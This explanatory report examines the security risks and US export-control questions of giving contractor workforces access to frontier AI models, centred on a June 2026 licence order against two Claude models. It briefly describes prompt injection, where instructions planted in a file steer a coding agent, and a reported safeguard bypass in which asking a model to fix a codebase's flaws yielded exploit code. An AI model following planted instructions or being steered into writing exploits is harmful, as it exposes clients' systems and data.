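# Giving frontier AI models to contractor workforces across borders: security and export controls

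## Contractor workforces and the ways they reach a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models available at a given time. People usually reach one over the internet, through an account with the company that runs it (the provider). Many of these users now work for contractor firms, which do work for other organisations (their clients). A contractor firm may be an IT outsourcer that maintains a bank's software, a consultancy that rebuilds an insurer's claims process, or a data-work company that pays people to rate and test AI models. The largest firms employ hundreds of thousands of people in dozens of countries, and many of those people spend the day working in a client's computer systems.

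Giving contractors a frontier model creates security and legal problems. A contractor with access to both a client's source code and a capable model can leak the code, misuse the model, or have both stolen. Because the contractor is often a foreign citizen outside the United States, US export rules may also apply, even though nobody ships anything or transfers any model files.

Access is hard to control because no single company involved has all the facts needed to decide whether a given worker may show a given file to the model. The provider sees an account and its prompts, but it has usually sold to a company and never dealt with the person typing. The contractor firm knows that person from its payroll but may know little about what the client's files contain. The client knows which files are sensitive but may know the worker only as a name on a staffing list. Sometimes a cloud company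 resells the model or a subcontractor employs the worker, which spreads the facts across even more companies.

### The scale of current deployments

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, announced that Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), India's largest IT services company, would give Claude to 50,000 of its employees in 56 countries, across engineering, finance, legal, marketing and sales. TCS will also build and run Claude systems for clients in fields including banking, health care, public services and aviation. TCS gets an enterprise-wide licence and early access to Claude models, according to *TCS partners with Anthropic to scale enterprise AI*, a news item on TCS's regulatory filing. TCS had made the deal public on 11 June, one day before a US government directive led Anthropic to withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from all customers, as Outlook Business'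 *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 AI Models Globally* reported.

Older deals cover more people. In October 2025, the accounting and consulting network Deloitte arranged for Claude to be available to more than 470,000 people, in effect its whole workforce (Anthropic, *Deloitte will make Claude available to 470,000 people across its global network*, 2025). A month later, the IT services company Cognizant followed with a plan for up to 350,000 employees (Anthropic, *Cognizant will make Claude available to 350,000 employees*).

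Claude being available to 350,000 staff does not mean that all of them use it. Cognizant (2026) counted a little over 30,000 staff who had completed Claude training by July 2026. Business Standard's *Cognizant sets up Claude Frontier group with over 25,000 professionals* reported that the number trained or certified had passed 44,000 by November. That is about an eighth of the 350,000, and it measures training rather than use.

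Anthropic (2025) said in December 2025 that about 30,000 Accenture professionals would receive training on Claude, and that tens of thousands of Accenture developers would get Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Accenture's biggest rollout is of a different product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant inside Word, Outlook and Teams. It is going to around 743,000 people, according to Microsoft's *Accenture is rolling out Copilot to a workforce the size of Denver*. Accenture (2026) put its headcount at about 814,000 in October.

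When Anthropic and Infosys, another Indian outsourcer, announced their collaboration in February, Infosys developers were already using Claude Code, but Anthropic (2026) gave no seat count. In June Microsoft (2026) reported that Infosys, TCS and Wipro each had more than 100,000 Copilot licences, up from deployments of 50,000 announced six months earlier. More than 91% of Infosys's users were active in a given month. Wipro's staff were sending 7.5 million prompts a month, too many for any team of human reviewers to read, and had built more than 29,000 agents for their own use.

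All these numbers come from companies with something to sell, and a licence can allow only limited use. From 1 October 2026, Accenture limited most of its Claude users to $29 of use each a month, according to Mint's *Accenture sets ₹2,700 per employee monthly limit on Claude AI usage*, which drew on an internal memo obtained by 404 Media. Some employees had been using more than $1,000 worth.

### Who holds the account

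In most of these deals, the contractor firm buys seats for its own staff. The firm holds the account, its administrators decide who gets a login, and its personnel department knows who each worker is. The provider has a contract with the firm and, usually, a list of work email addresses. Some of the data at risk is the firm's own, but much of it belongs to clients because staff use the seats for client work.

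The people who hold licences keep changing. Accenture warned staff in its October memo that it might reassign licences, Mint reported, and anyone who wants more than the monthly allowance must name the project or team that will pay. The purpose is budgeting, but tying extra use to a project code also gives a firm something a security team would want, a rough record of which client's work the model was used for.

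A contractor firm may also be made up of several companies. Deloitte's member firms are legally separate entities in more than 150 countries, and none of them can bind another, so a provider that sells to Deloitte is dealing with many employers under one name. Resale can put another company between the provider and the worker. Microsoft's Copilot runs on models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, so an Accenture employee can use Claude even if Accenture deals only with Microsoft. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Claude through their cloud services too. Contractor firms work with more than one provider. Business Today noted that TCS has partnerships with OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral, so one engineer may hold accounts under several sets of terms.

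In another arrangement, the client buys the model and lets outsourced staff use its account. The client controls the settings, and the exposed data is mainly its own. But it doesn't know the individual workers, because the contractor firm hired them and checked their passports, if anyone did. The provider may be unable to tell an outsourced developer in another country from an employee in the client's own office. This kind of work is now a large part of what consultancies sell. Accenture has engineers who embed Claude in client environments, and in October 2026 it announced a programme with the software company Workday whose teams will work inside clients' own processes, data and controls.

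The two are hard to tell apart in real contracts. Cognizant expects Claude to analyse the codebases of Travelport, a travel-technology company, but did not specify whose account will be used. Under the managed service that Cognizant launched in November, the contractor firm supplies the licensed access and runs the Claude systems for the client, so the client's data is processed under someone else's licence. HCLTech, another Indian outsourcer, is building Claude into its software products, according to The New Indian Express' *HCLTech partners with Anthropic to expand enterprise AI deployment with safety controls*, so a client's staff could use the model without a Claude account.

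In the remaining arrangement, the provider is itself the client. AI companies pay outside workers to write difficult questions, grade a model's answers and try to make it misbehave, sometimes before release. The provider controls the model through either its own rating tool or a connection to the contractor firm's platform. The contractor firm recruits the workers and knows who they are, but the provider may know them only by a number. This arrangement exposes the provider's own secrets, including its training methods and the abilities of unannounced models.

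Mercor, a three-year-old American company, is a prominent supplier of such workers and said in October 2025 that it managed about 30,000 of them. Weinberg and Hornstein, citing financial documents, reported in *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* that it took in $614 million in gross revenue in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from makers of AI models. Its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so a weakness at Mercor could affect three rival providers. Mercor screens each applicant with a 20-minute video interview conducted by an AI voice agent, according to Contrary Research. The interview tests skill, not whether the applicant is the person named on the profile.

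Third parties' data can also leak in here, because raters are hired for what they learned in other jobs. TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share* reported that one Mercor advertisement sought a start-up founder or technology chief who "can authorize access to a substantial, production codebase". A founder may well have that authority, but an ordinary employee with the same code on a laptop does not.

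### What the worker receives

A chat seat is a personal login to a conversation window. A dishonest worker needs no skill to paste a confidential document into it, ask it for help with a fraud, or lend the password to a friend. Anyone who steals the login gets the saved conversations, which may hold months of client material. Many seats also give access to company files. At Accenture, Copilot can draw on documents in the company's SharePoint and OneDrive stores, which hold 24 petabytes, though each worker's permissions limit what it can retrieve.

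A coding agent reads a repository (where a team keeps its source code), edits files and runs commands, generally with whatever permissions the worker has. According to Anthropic, Cognizant connects Claude Code to developer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to other software. With an agent like this, a dishonest worker can search an unfamiliar codebase in an afternoon for passwords or a place to hide a flaw. A thief who gains the worker's access can do the same, and an outsider who plants misleading instructions in a file may get the agent to follow them without stealing a login.

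An API (application programming interface) key is a string of characters that lets a program call the model directly. The key is not tied to a particular person, so anyone who copies it can use it from anywhere, at the owner's expense, until someone cancels it. This makes keys useful for resale to people whom the provider would refuse as customers. Keys also suit distillation (training one model on another's answers), because a program can collect millions of answers, which would take a person in a chat window years.

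A pre-release endpoint is a network address at which an unreleased model responds. The provider may still be testing the model's safeguards, or may later decide that it is too dangerous to release widely. A dishonest rater could describe the model to a competitor, save its answers, or use an ability that the provider later withholds. In April 2026 Anthropic investigated a report of unauthorised access to a restricted model through a vendor's environment. TCS's "early access" may also let some staff of an ordinary outsourcer use models before release, depending on how early it is.

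Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who holds them can run the model on their own hardware, remove its safeguards and pass on copies without the provider's knowledge. A provider can cancel a seat, revoke a key or shut down an endpoint within minutes, but it cannot recall stolen weights. No provider has announced handing over weights in any of the deals above. The workers get remote access instead, and the difference matters a good deal in export law, which developed around things that could be shipped or emailed.

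### The US export rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers controls on dual-use exports, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. It grants and refuses licences, investigates violations and publishes lists of foreign companies that American suppliers may not freely deal with. It can also send a single company a private letter, which lawyers call an is-informed letter, saying that certain transactions now need a licence.

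BIS enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). An exporter first works out how the rules classify an item, then checks that classification against the destination, the recipient and the intended use. Most ordinary commercial software going to most countries needs no licence. The EAR cover information as well as objects, so a manufacturing procedure can need a licence just as a machine can. They can also treat a release of controlled technology or source code within the United States as an export (a "deemed export") to the recipient's country. This can apply if an engineer in Ohio reveals such material to a foreign person there (broadly, someone who is not a US citizen, permanent resident or protected person such as a refugee).

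The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover defence articles and related technical data, such as drawings, specifications and test results. The ITAR are stricter than the EAR because sending ITAR technical data abroad generally requires the department's approval, even to a friendly country, unless an exemption applies. An aerospace company can easily have work under both sets of rules, such as an airliner part under the EAR and a fighter part under the ITAR, and sometimes the same engineers design both.

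### An invented example

Suppose Norvane, an Indian contractor firm with subsidiaries in the Philippines, Poland and Canada, buys 50,000 seats from a US provider. Each seat includes chat and a coding agent. Two hundred of Norvane's workers maintain software for Aldermark, an aircraft parts supplier in Ohio. Of these workers, 90 are in Pune, 50 in Manila, 35 in Kraków and 25 in Toronto.

Most of the systems they maintain are routine, mainly for purchasing, payroll and stock control. One repository holds the software for the rigs on which Aldermark tests parts for civil airliners. Another contains specifications for a military part, in a folder that an Aldermark employee put there years ago and forgot.

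The workers differ in employer, citizenship and location. A local staffing agency employs a third of the Manila team. One of the Toronto engineers is a Chinese citizen with permanent residence in Canada. A developer in Kraków works a few weeks each year from a relative's flat in another country and has not told anyone.

An engineer in Pune asks a coding agent to search a test rig's code repository and find out why a pressure reading is wrong. The agent reads forty files, sends parts of them to the provider's servers in the United States, and returns corrected code to India with a paragraph explaining how the rig works.

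## The June 2026 order against foreign access to two Claude models

In June 2026 the US government told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign person use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The requirement would have covered an engineer in Pune as well as an Indian citizen working on a visa in Anthropic's own offices. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign persons from its other users, so it switched both models off for everyone. This was the first known case of the United States using export controls against a specific frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

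### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI. It gave federal agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for developers to work with the government before releasing a model, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). A developer could give the government up to 30 days' access to a new model before passing it to "trusted partners", organisations approved for early access. The May draft had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The National Security Agency would run classified tests to help decide which models the framework covered.

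The order also disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (quoted in Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, 2026). But BIS already had licensing powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and it used them against Anthropic before the agencies had finished designing the voluntary framework.

### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with safeguards meant to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations doing defensive security work.

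Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's is-informed letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday. Bloomberg obtained a copy. Lutnick required a licence for any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented an Anthropic customer in a suit over the letter.

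The ban applied to any "foreign person", a legal term that excludes US permanent residents but includes companies not incorporated in the United States, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. It therefore didn't cover a Brazilian with a green card in Ohio, but it did cover an Indian company, whatever passports its staff held. Anthropic's announcement referred to "foreign nationals" instead, and some news reports went further and wrote that only US citizens could keep access.

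Lutnick justified the order on the grounds of an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The rule he cited concerns military intelligence in specific countries, but his letter covered foreigners from every country. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the finding a factual basis, but calls a worldwide requirement covering every foreign person "without precedent". Lawyers also dispute whether letting someone use a model over the internet is an export.

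Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. They asked what technical evaluations the decision was based on and whether other models with the same abilities remained unrestricted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

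### Anthropic's shutdown and its objection

The letter took effect immediately, and Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". A provider usually has each customer's email address, payment method and internet address, none of which establishes citizenship. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for all customers, while its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that was testing the two models, also lost access.

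Anthropic complied but objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass (or "jailbreak") Fable 5's safeguards. By its account, the method essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws, and had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic argued that no provider can yet make safeguards impossible to bypass. It said that recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow bypass would, if every company were held to the same standard, "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so under a statute with a clear and transparent process.

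In its fuller account on 30 June, Anthropic acknowledged that researchers at Amazon had found the bypass and that, in one case, Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic then tried the same task on other models and reported that all of them could write that code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model. Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an interest in the result. Still, more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, and according to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's AI testers agreed that Fable's safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

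### Conflicting accounts of the trigger

Administration officials mostly attributed the order to the bypass and Anthropic's response to it. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote that officials had told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the problem and that Amodei had refused to fix it. Officials described the controls as "a last resort" after a day of tense calls, according to Politico's reporting in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

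Other reports start weeks earlier, with a dispute over Anthropic's customers. According to the Washington Post, Anthropic had shown the administration a list of 111 organisations due to receive Mythos, then disclosed that about 50 more already had it (Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos*). One recipient was a South Korean telecoms company that officials believed had ties to China. Wired identified it as SK Telecom, the country's largest mobile carrier, and reported that days before the June letter, the White House had ordered Anthropic to revoke the company's access (Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*). South Korea's three major operators denied involvement, according to Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*.

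*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported a stronger claim, that officials suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations about the bypass and the controls.

The two explanations are compatible. *트럼프 정부, 中 연계 韓 통신사 접근 발견 후 앤스로픽 신뢰 무너져*, 최's Korean summary of the Washington Post's account, says that officials at the Pentagon, the CIA and the National Security Agency were already pressing for export controls while others urged caution, and that a warning from Amazon's chief executive on 11 June decided the matter. One official told the Post that the controls would end once the administration was sure that Anthropic knew everyone who had received Mythos and had strengthened Fable's protections. That suggests the customer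 list mattered as well as the bypass, though the evidence about the list comes from unnamed officials, whereas Anthropic has publicly confirmed the bypass.

For a contractor firm, the customer dispute is the more worrying of the two, because a firm can do little in a week to change its shareholders or business partners, while a provider can repair a safeguard with a software update.

### Trusted partners return on 26 June

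Two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, this time to its chief compute officer, Tom Brown. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in the letter's Annex A and their "foreign national employees", or to let its own foreign staff use it. Lutnick kept the right to change the list of entities at any time.

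The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, so the version built for the public stayed unavailable while a vetted group regained access to the version with fewer safeguards.

Accounts of the group's size differ. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put it at more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Anthropic called it "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers". Both descriptions could fit the same list, but Axios and Semafor quoted the letter without printing its annex. About 200 firms had access to Mythos through Glasswing earlier in June, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026), so many of them were probably still waiting.

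### The end of the controls on 30 June

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models four days later. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026), drawing on a copy of the letter, reported that the Commerce Department could reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing it and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

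Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July through Anthropic's own products, with access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft to follow. It now has a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also stops more harmless requests and passes them to Opus 4.8 instead. This happens during routine coding and debugging, which take up much of the day for a team that maintains a client's software.

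Reports differ on how widely Mythos 5 was restored. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, wrote that both models were back for users worldwide. On 30 June, Anthropic said it had restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations and was still working with the government to restore access for other Glasswing members, American and foreign. A one-line update the next day described access to both models as restored, as did a notice that Anthropic wrote into a later model's instructions, which Willison (2026) published in August.

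The most likely explanation is that the legal ban ended for everyone on 30 June, but Mythos 5 was still available only by invitation, with the government still involved in the invitations. Neither the update nor the August notice gives the number of foreign organisations that had regained access to the model.

### The Legion LegalTech suit

Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, sued the federal government over the directive while the models were off. It builds drafting and case-management tools for lawyers on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. The company filed the suit in Washington, DC, on 23 June, asking the court to set the directive aside and calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

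Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the export-control statutes (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)). It also argued that the model and its answers were "informational materials", which Congress has shielded from some economic sanctions. The letter did not bar Legion's American staff, so part of Legion's loss came from how Anthropic complied. The Canadian developers would have lost access however Anthropic complied.

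Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, as its lawyers confirmed in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No court ruled on the merits, so the government's power to issue such an order again remains untested.

### Restrictions on other models

In June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to partners that the US government had approved, and released it more widely later. For a contractor firm without approval, the limit had much the same effect as a ban during those weeks. But OpenAI was responding to a request from the administration, and reports mention no licence requirement.

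According to Digital Today, a US official said in June that the White House had no plan to extend the Anthropic controls to other companies. Spencer Fane's lawyers reviewed the episode in mid-July and mentioned only one other restricted release, GPT-5.6. But is-informed letters are private, and the public learned of this one because Anthropic announced it. A provider that received a narrower letter, covering a few customers or countries, might have no reason to publish it.

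### What the letters would have meant for Norvane

If Norvane, the invented Indian contractor firm, had bought its 50,000 seats from Anthropic and they had included Fable 5, the letter of 12 June would have required a licence for all 200 people working on Aldermark's software to keep using the model. Norvane could not have applied for one itself, because Lutnick had addressed the requirement to Anthropic.

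The second letter is more complicated. Norvane would not have been on a list of US institutions, but the table is based on the assumption that Annex A named its Indian parent company and no other company in the group.

| Site | Letter of 12 June (Fable 5 and Mythos 5) | Letter of 26 June (Mythos 5 only), if the list had named Norvane's Indian parent |
|---|---|---|
| Pune, 90 workers | Licence needed for all. On the letter's wording, even a US citizen posted there counts, because India is a "destination". | No licence needed for the parent's own foreign employees. |
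| Manila, 50 workers | Licence needed for all, including the third employed by a staffing agency. | Unclear. A separate subsidiary employs most of them, and the agency workers are a further step away. |
| Kraków, 35 workers | Licence needed for all. The developer who secretly works from another country is no worse off, because the letter covers every country. | Unclear, because they work for a separate subsidiary. |
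| Toronto, 25 workers | Licence needed for all. The Chinese citizen is in the same position as the Canadians. | Unclear, for the same reason as in Kraków. |

If the list had named Aldermark instead, that company's own foreign engineers could have used Mythos 5. Norvane's 200 workers could have used it only if "employees" included contract workers, which is unclear from the published passages.

The first letter did not cover Aldermark's American citizens and green-card holders, though they lost the models with everyone else. Before Aldermark could safely turn Fable 5 back on for them alone, it would have had to find any internal tool that automatically sent code to the model and passed the answers to Pune. National Law Review warned that such indirect use could also count as an export, even if the foreign worker never logs in to the model.

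From 1 July all four sites could use Fable 5 again without a licence.

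## Whether giving someone access to a model is an export

When the Commerce Department barred foreign persons from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it assumed that letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. If that is correct, BIS can require a licence for remote use of any frontier model, and Norvane could lose its 50,000 seats at an hour's notice. If it is not, an ordinary seat needs no export licence, although some of the files and answers sent through it might need one.

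The wording of the EAR mostly favours treating an ordinary user account as a service, which is not an export. The government has a much stronger case that giving access is an export when the user can copy the weights. Since November 2026, the government has also controlled some of the chips that run models abroad.

### Definitions in the EAR

Section 734.13 of the EAR covers two kinds of export that matter here. The simpler kind is shipping or transmitting an item out of the United States in any manner. An Aldermark employee who emails a program to Pune or carries it there on a laptop has exported it, even if the recipient is American.

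The other kind is the deemed export, a release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. It counts as an export to that person's "most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency". If an Aldermark manager in Ohio shows controlled source code to an Indian engineer on a work visa, Aldermark has exported the code to India.

Under section 734.14, sending an item that the EAR cover from one foreign country to another is a reexport. If Norvane's Pune office forwards Aldermark's test-rig software to Manila, US rules still apply, even though no American takes part. A deemed reexport is a release abroad to someone from a third country. If an engineer from Pune reads the source code while visiting the Kraków office, the law treats the code as having been sent to India.

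Under section 734.15, a release can happen when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or through a conversation or written exchange. "Technology" here means information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, such as a drawing, a process recipe or a repair manual. Source code is the form of a program that people write and read, and object code is the form a computer runs.

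Section 734.13 excludes object code from deemed exports, so Aldermark can give the Indian engineer in Ohio a compiled program without exporting anything. Sending the same program to Pune is an ordinary export.

### Weights, answers and chips

The weights are a file, so they fit these definitions easily. A provider that sends weights to India has transmitted them out of the United States. If it lets a foreign researcher in California work with them directly, it has probably released technology, according to Harvard Law Review. Only a few people at a provider can work with the weights directly, and none of Norvane's workers is among them.

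A worker with an account sends a prompt to the provider's servers, which run the model on their chips and send back text. The worker never receives the weights, the source code or a description of the model's design. If the servers are in the United States, only the model's answer leaves the country.

BIS has restricted exports of the most advanced chips since October 2022. But once a chip is in a data centre in Malaysia, a company in China can rent its computing power without anyone moving the chip again.

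Lutnick's June letter named the models themselves. It covered sending or taking them out of the country and releasing them to a foreign person. Anthropic did neither with the weights when it served ordinary customers, so the letter could restrict those customers only if using the service counts as sending or taking the model abroad or releasing it to a foreign person.

### The government's argument

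Legion LegalTech dropped its lawsuit before any court had ruled, so lawyers have had to work out the government's argument from the letter and from BIS's earlier positions. It needs four claims to be true:

1. The model is technology or software subject to the EAR.
2. Answering a prompt releases the model to the user or transmits it abroad.
3. Releasing it to a foreign person, or transmitting it abroad, is an export.
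4. Section 744.22 of the EAR and section 4817 of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act, let BIS require a licence for that export worldwide.

If answering a prompt releases or transmits the model, it is an export under the definitions, unless the exclusion for object code applies. The other claims are more doubtful.

### Whether the EAR cover the model

The EAR cover most items that are in the United States or originate there, including many that aren't on any control list. BIS can restrict even an unlisted item for particular uses, such as military intelligence, so Commerce didn't need to list Fable 5 to restrict it.

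It is less clear whether weights are technology or software. BIS classed them as technology in 2025, which suits the government because the deemed export rule covers technology. But weights also resemble object code, since a computer runs them and a person who reads them learns almost nothing. If a court accepted that comparison, a foreign employee of Anthropic could handle weights in California without a deemed export, though sending the weights abroad would still be an export.

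Anthropic might also have relied on section 734.7, which excludes published software from the EAR. Harvard Law Review calls this argument plausible, but the exclusion fits Fable 5 badly. It covers software that the public can obtain without restrictions on passing it on. Anyone could subscribe to Fable 5, but no subscriber got a copy of the model, and Mythos 5 was never open to the public. The exclusion fits an open-weight model much better, because the developer posts the weights for anyone to download.

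The argument that the model was published is more useful to Anthropic as a reply to the claim about prompts. If Commerce insists that every user of Fable 5 receives the model, then Anthropic had already given it to hundreds of millions of people, which looks a lot like publishing it.

### Whether an answer releases the model

BIS's own advice is a large obstacle to the government arguing that giving someone access to a model is an export. In a 2009 advisory opinion, BIS concluded that selling computing capacity was not subject to the EAR because the seller was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the opinion as widely cited guidance for cloud computing.

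In a 2011 opinion, BIS extended this reasoning to cloud companies, advising that they do not make a deemed export merely because their foreign administrators can see technology that customers have stored. In a 2014 opinion, it took a similar view of software that customers use over the internet without downloading it. A chat seat is closest to the 2014 case, since the provider runs its own program and the customer sees only the results.

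The government can reply that advisory opinions answer particular companies' questions and that BIS may change its mind. BIS partly did so in a May 2025 policy statement that updated its earlier opinions (BIS, 2025). It warned that access to advanced chips for training AI models might need a licence, because it could enable military-intelligence uses or weapons of mass destruction in Macau or Country Group D:5 (countries under a US arms embargo). This weakens the earlier opinions as a defence for a company that rents chips to a Chinese AI developer, but it has little bearing on an engineer in Pune who asks an already trained model about a pressure reading.

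Commerce could also argue that a frontier model is unlike anything BIS had in mind in 2009. Customers who rented servers at the time supplied their own programs, whereas a Mythos 5 user benefits from the provider's work, including the model's ability to find security flaws. This difference is a good reason to want a control, but it doesn't show that the model itself has been transferred.

When BIS revised the EAR's definitions in 2016, it made "release" harder to interpret broadly. It explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. On that reasoning, Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a model's answer as a release of the model. If a model's answer is not a release, Commerce had no authority over foreign users inside the United States.

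Under the EAR, giving someone a password or decryption key can require a licence if the giver knows that it will release controlled technology or software. This rule concerns credentials that open the technology itself, such as an engineer's login to the server where Anthropic keeps its weights. A Norvane worker's login opens only a conversation window or a coding agent, so the rule would not help the government.

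### Copying a model through its answers

The government's best reply is based on distillation. If a user can copy some of a model's abilities from its answers, then access to the model does reveal those abilities, though slowly. Anthropic cannot easily dismiss this argument, because it has often warned that DeepSeek and other foreign AI laboratories have extracted abilities from its models this way.

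Harvard Law Review compares distilling a model to reconstructing source code from object code. A skilled engineer can reconstruct source code this way, slowly and imperfectly, yet the EAR exclude object code from deemed exports. If the possibility of laborious extraction doesn't make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make giving access to a model one.

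The comparison works for a foreign engineer in Ohio but not for one in Pune, because sending object code abroad is an export even if nobody reverse-engineers it. For the engineer in Pune, the argument against calling access an export is that the provider never sends the program. Even successful distillation produces a new model with different weights that imitates some of the original's behaviour, so it doesn't deliver the item named in Lutnick's letter.

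Distillation also takes far more answers than most users collect. A rule designed to stop it would restrict bulk automated queries or the use of answers for training, whereas the letter barred a foreign person's very first prompt. Contractor firms still pose some risk, because a large firm's stored conversations could be valuable training material for someone else, even if no worker meant to copy anything.

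The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested getting around the problem of release by treating individual answers from a model as controlled technology. But the letter did not mention answers or any controlled item they might help someone build.

### The authority for a worldwide requirement

Section 744.22 prohibits exports that the exporter knows are for military-intelligence uses or users in a set of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela. It also lets the government send is-informed letters when the risk of diversion to such users is unacceptable. The government can argue that diversion may begin in any country, since a user in Seoul or Kraków could pass material to Beijing.

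That argument could justify a letter about a customer with suspected Chinese ties. It is much less convincing as a reason to cover every foreign person in the world, including Legion's Canadian developers, because almost any export carries some risk that somebody will pass it on. On that reading, BIS could use a rule about a few countries to control all trade in any useful item. The letter also didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the two models made possible. Section 744.22 applies only to exports, reexports and transfers within a country, so it can't turn a service into an export.

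Section 4817 covers emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The interim controls it allows include telling a person that an export needs a licence, which is what Lutnick did. But the section applies to technologies that federal agencies have first identified through a joint process, with an opportunity for public comment.

Kessler, the head of BIS, has acknowledged that no interagency review took place. BIS included artificial intelligence in a 2018 list of fields it was considering for control, but considering a whole field is very different from identifying a technology. Unless Commerce can point to an earlier identification that covers these models, section 4817 gives the order little support.

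An order with a weak legal basis can still last a long time. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law normally used to challenge federal agencies. Instead, a customer has to argue that BIS exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. In the meantime, a provider that ignores a letter from BIS risks criminal penalties, and few companies would take that risk to contest the meaning of "release".

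Other laws do cover services. Section 744.6 of the EAR restricts Americans from supporting foreign military intelligence, even when they export nothing, so it could apply to a provider that knowingly served such a user. The Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia cover certain cloud-based services. But those sanctions are issued under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which protects "informational materials" and gives Treasury no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter. Neither law offers an easy way to bar all foreigners from a commercial model.

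### The short-lived control on weights

BIS once wrote a rule specifically for frontier models. It issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which lawyers call the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration. The rule created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and added a control on the weights of certain closed models. Its entry for weights was Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091. An ECCN identifies an item on the Commerce Control List, and the E in 4E091 marks the item as technology.

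The entry covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, but not open-weight models, whose weights are already public. A provider would have needed a licence to send covered weights to most of the world, with an exception for companies from the United States and some of its allies.

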